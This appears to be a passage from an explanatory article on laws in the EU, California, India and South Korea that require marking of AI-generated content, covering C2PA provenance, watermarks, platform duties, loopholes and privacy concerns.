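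India's rules, in force since February 20, 2026, require AI services to label synthetic media and embed metadata where feasible. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label synthetic uploads. Platforms that don't comply risk losing their protection from liability for what users post.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires AI companies to disclose that their output is AI-generated. Violators can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A social network that only distributes other people's content has no equivalent duty to preserve or display marks.

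### Whether the mark reaches the viewer

Suppose Ana, who lives in France, makes an AI picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social network. The AI company must mark the picture, but Ana doesn't have to label it, because the European Commission exempts people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, even if they post them on social media. If Ana regularly made money from her posts, she would count as a professional and have to disclose that the picture was AI-made.

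The social network can remove the company's mark without breaking the AI Act. The Commission doesn't treat a platform as a deployer if it only distributes content that others made. Platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act doesn't require them to. Ana, the AI company and the network can therefore all comply with the Act while Ben sees a picture with no label.

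Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may fill part of this gap. It puts separate duties on very large platforms that spread deepfakes (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). But it deals with a platform's overall risks and doesn't specifically require the platform to keep a C2PA manifest.

If Ana and Ben lived in California, then from January 2027 the network would also have to detect the AI company's provenance data and show Ben a clear notice that names the generator and states whether the data has a digital signature. It could let him inspect the data in its own app, offer a copy of the file that contains the data, or link to the data on another site, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

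The law has loopholes. It requires platforms to avoid knowingly removing provenance data only when this is "technically feasible", and platforms already argue that preserving manifests is difficult. Instead of leaving the data in the file, a platform might save it and display it in its app, so users would have to trust the platform to report it accurately.

The duties also apply only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's standard probably qualifies, but Google's SynthID watermark may not, because it is a company's own technology. A platform might therefore be free to ignore a SynthID watermark even when it is the only mark left. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for state senators, records that late amendments removed several requirements first proposed for platforms and device makers.

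The invented rates used earlier to explain mass adoption show why platform duties matter. In that example, making everyone sign raised the share of content whose signature reached the viewer only from 2% to 4%. If platforms also preserved 90% of signatures and checked 90% of those, and viewers still noticed 20% of the results, the share would be about 16% (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Most of the remaining loss would come from viewers not noticing the result, which a law can influence only through the label's design and placement.

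None of these calculations covers fakes from generators that don't comply with the law. The EU applies Article 50 to open-source AI systems, but not to providers of models or other components that aren't complete systems. From January 2027, California's rule for download sites will go further and cover websites that offer a generative system's source code or model weights, according to Mayer Brown (2025). But users may still be able to disable the marks after downloading a system.

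### How companies are complying

Microsoft's approach shows what a company may do when the law requires marks but C2PA doesn't suit the product. Microsoft (2026) describes three kinds of marks for text and files from Copilot, its AI assistant:

| Mark | Where Microsoft uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Files that Copilot creates | May disappear when someone edits the file |
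| An identifier in the file's metadata | Office files created or edited with AI features | Doesn't show which parts AI wrote, or whether it wrote any particular part |
| An invisible watermark | Text that the AI model generates | Requires the model provider's detection tool |

The C2PA standard doesn't yet support Office's editing features, including shared editing of a document. The identifier survives normal editing in Microsoft's apps, but Microsoft describes only the Content Credentials as digitally signed. The mark with the strongest proof of origin is therefore the most likely to disappear in ordinary office work. Rewriting the text or saving it in another format can remove the other marks too.

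None of the three is visible on the page. A colleague who opens a report won't see that Copilot wrote it unless the author adds a notice or the colleague uses suitable software.

Other companies have combined new commitments with existing systems. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) cites Google's work on C2PA and SynthID and lists Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the company's partners. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) points to Meta's labeling program and a research demonstration of a tool that detects Meta AI images. Signing the code as a provider doesn't commit Meta to labeling other companies' AI images on Instagram, where an audit in March found labels on only 14% of the AI content tested. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from Claude.

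The EU doesn't require news publishers to sign genuine photographs or video, but some do so voluntarily. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts (IPTC, 2026). A certificate identifying a publisher costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, but the IPTC expects most of the expense to come from adding signing to the newsroom's existing systems. California's device rule could eventually lead to more signed photographs, although it won't apply to the many older phones still in use in 2028.

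### Marks that only software can read

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency". She argues that a company can fully comply with the marking duty while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Most people also can't access the tools that detect it.

The code is meant to address this by requiring free detection and a common way to find the right detector. From February 2027, a fact-checker should no longer have to upload a suspicious picture to every AI company's website. Professional users must also add visible labels to deepfakes. These measures resolve much of the objection for fact-checkers and for content from businesses, but they don't cover Ball's example, because a private sender has no duty to label the picture and the recipient would have to suspect it before looking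 for a detector.

The California Legislature predicted that the state's rules would let people classify content on a large scale as "either authentic or artificial". That would require nearly all genuine content to carry a reliable mark. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes a more cautious prediction from the law's author, that "most people won't notice dramatic changes overnight".

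### Writing an unfinished standard into law

Another objection is that governments are relying on these technologies too early. Garina notes that no single marking technique meets all four of the AI Act's requirements, and that companies will have to use their own tests because no common benchmarks exist yet. C2PA also has unresolved security problems. For example, checking for revoked certificates is optional. If regulators accept a signed manifest as evidence of compliance, companies may have little reason to fix weaknesses that the law doesn't mention.

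The code's supporters can reasonably reply that it requires several techniques because each can fail, and that it doesn't tie companies to C2PA by name. It may be stricter than C2PA in one respect, since companies must timestamp their signed metadata where the time is available, while C2PA makes trusted timestamps optional. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* provides for a review at least every two years. A deadline may also get companies to solve problems they would otherwise postpone, such as making their detectors work together.

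The risk is greater if courts or the public treat a compliant mark as proof that a file's history is true. The AI Act requires marks that reveal the use of AI, but not a complete editing history, and it doesn't certify that an unmarked picture is real.

### Anonymous speech

The laws could also add to the risk that signing cameras pose to anonymous photographers. Under California's law, new cameras will record the maker, the model and the time by default, which could help investigators connect a photograph to the camera's owner.

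Legislators included some privacy protections. Users must be able to leave the mark out of their photographs, and AI companies' public detection tools must not reveal personal provenance data. The EU's code tells companies to keep private information out of the required metadata and encourages them to store it separately if a user asks to include it. The AI Act's exemption for personal use also lets people publish anonymous political cartoons without a label, but it covers deceptive pictures too.

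The option to turn marks off protects photographers less if viewers come to distrust unmarked pictures. The IPTC hopes that missing C2PA metadata alone will one day suggest that content might not be trustworthy.
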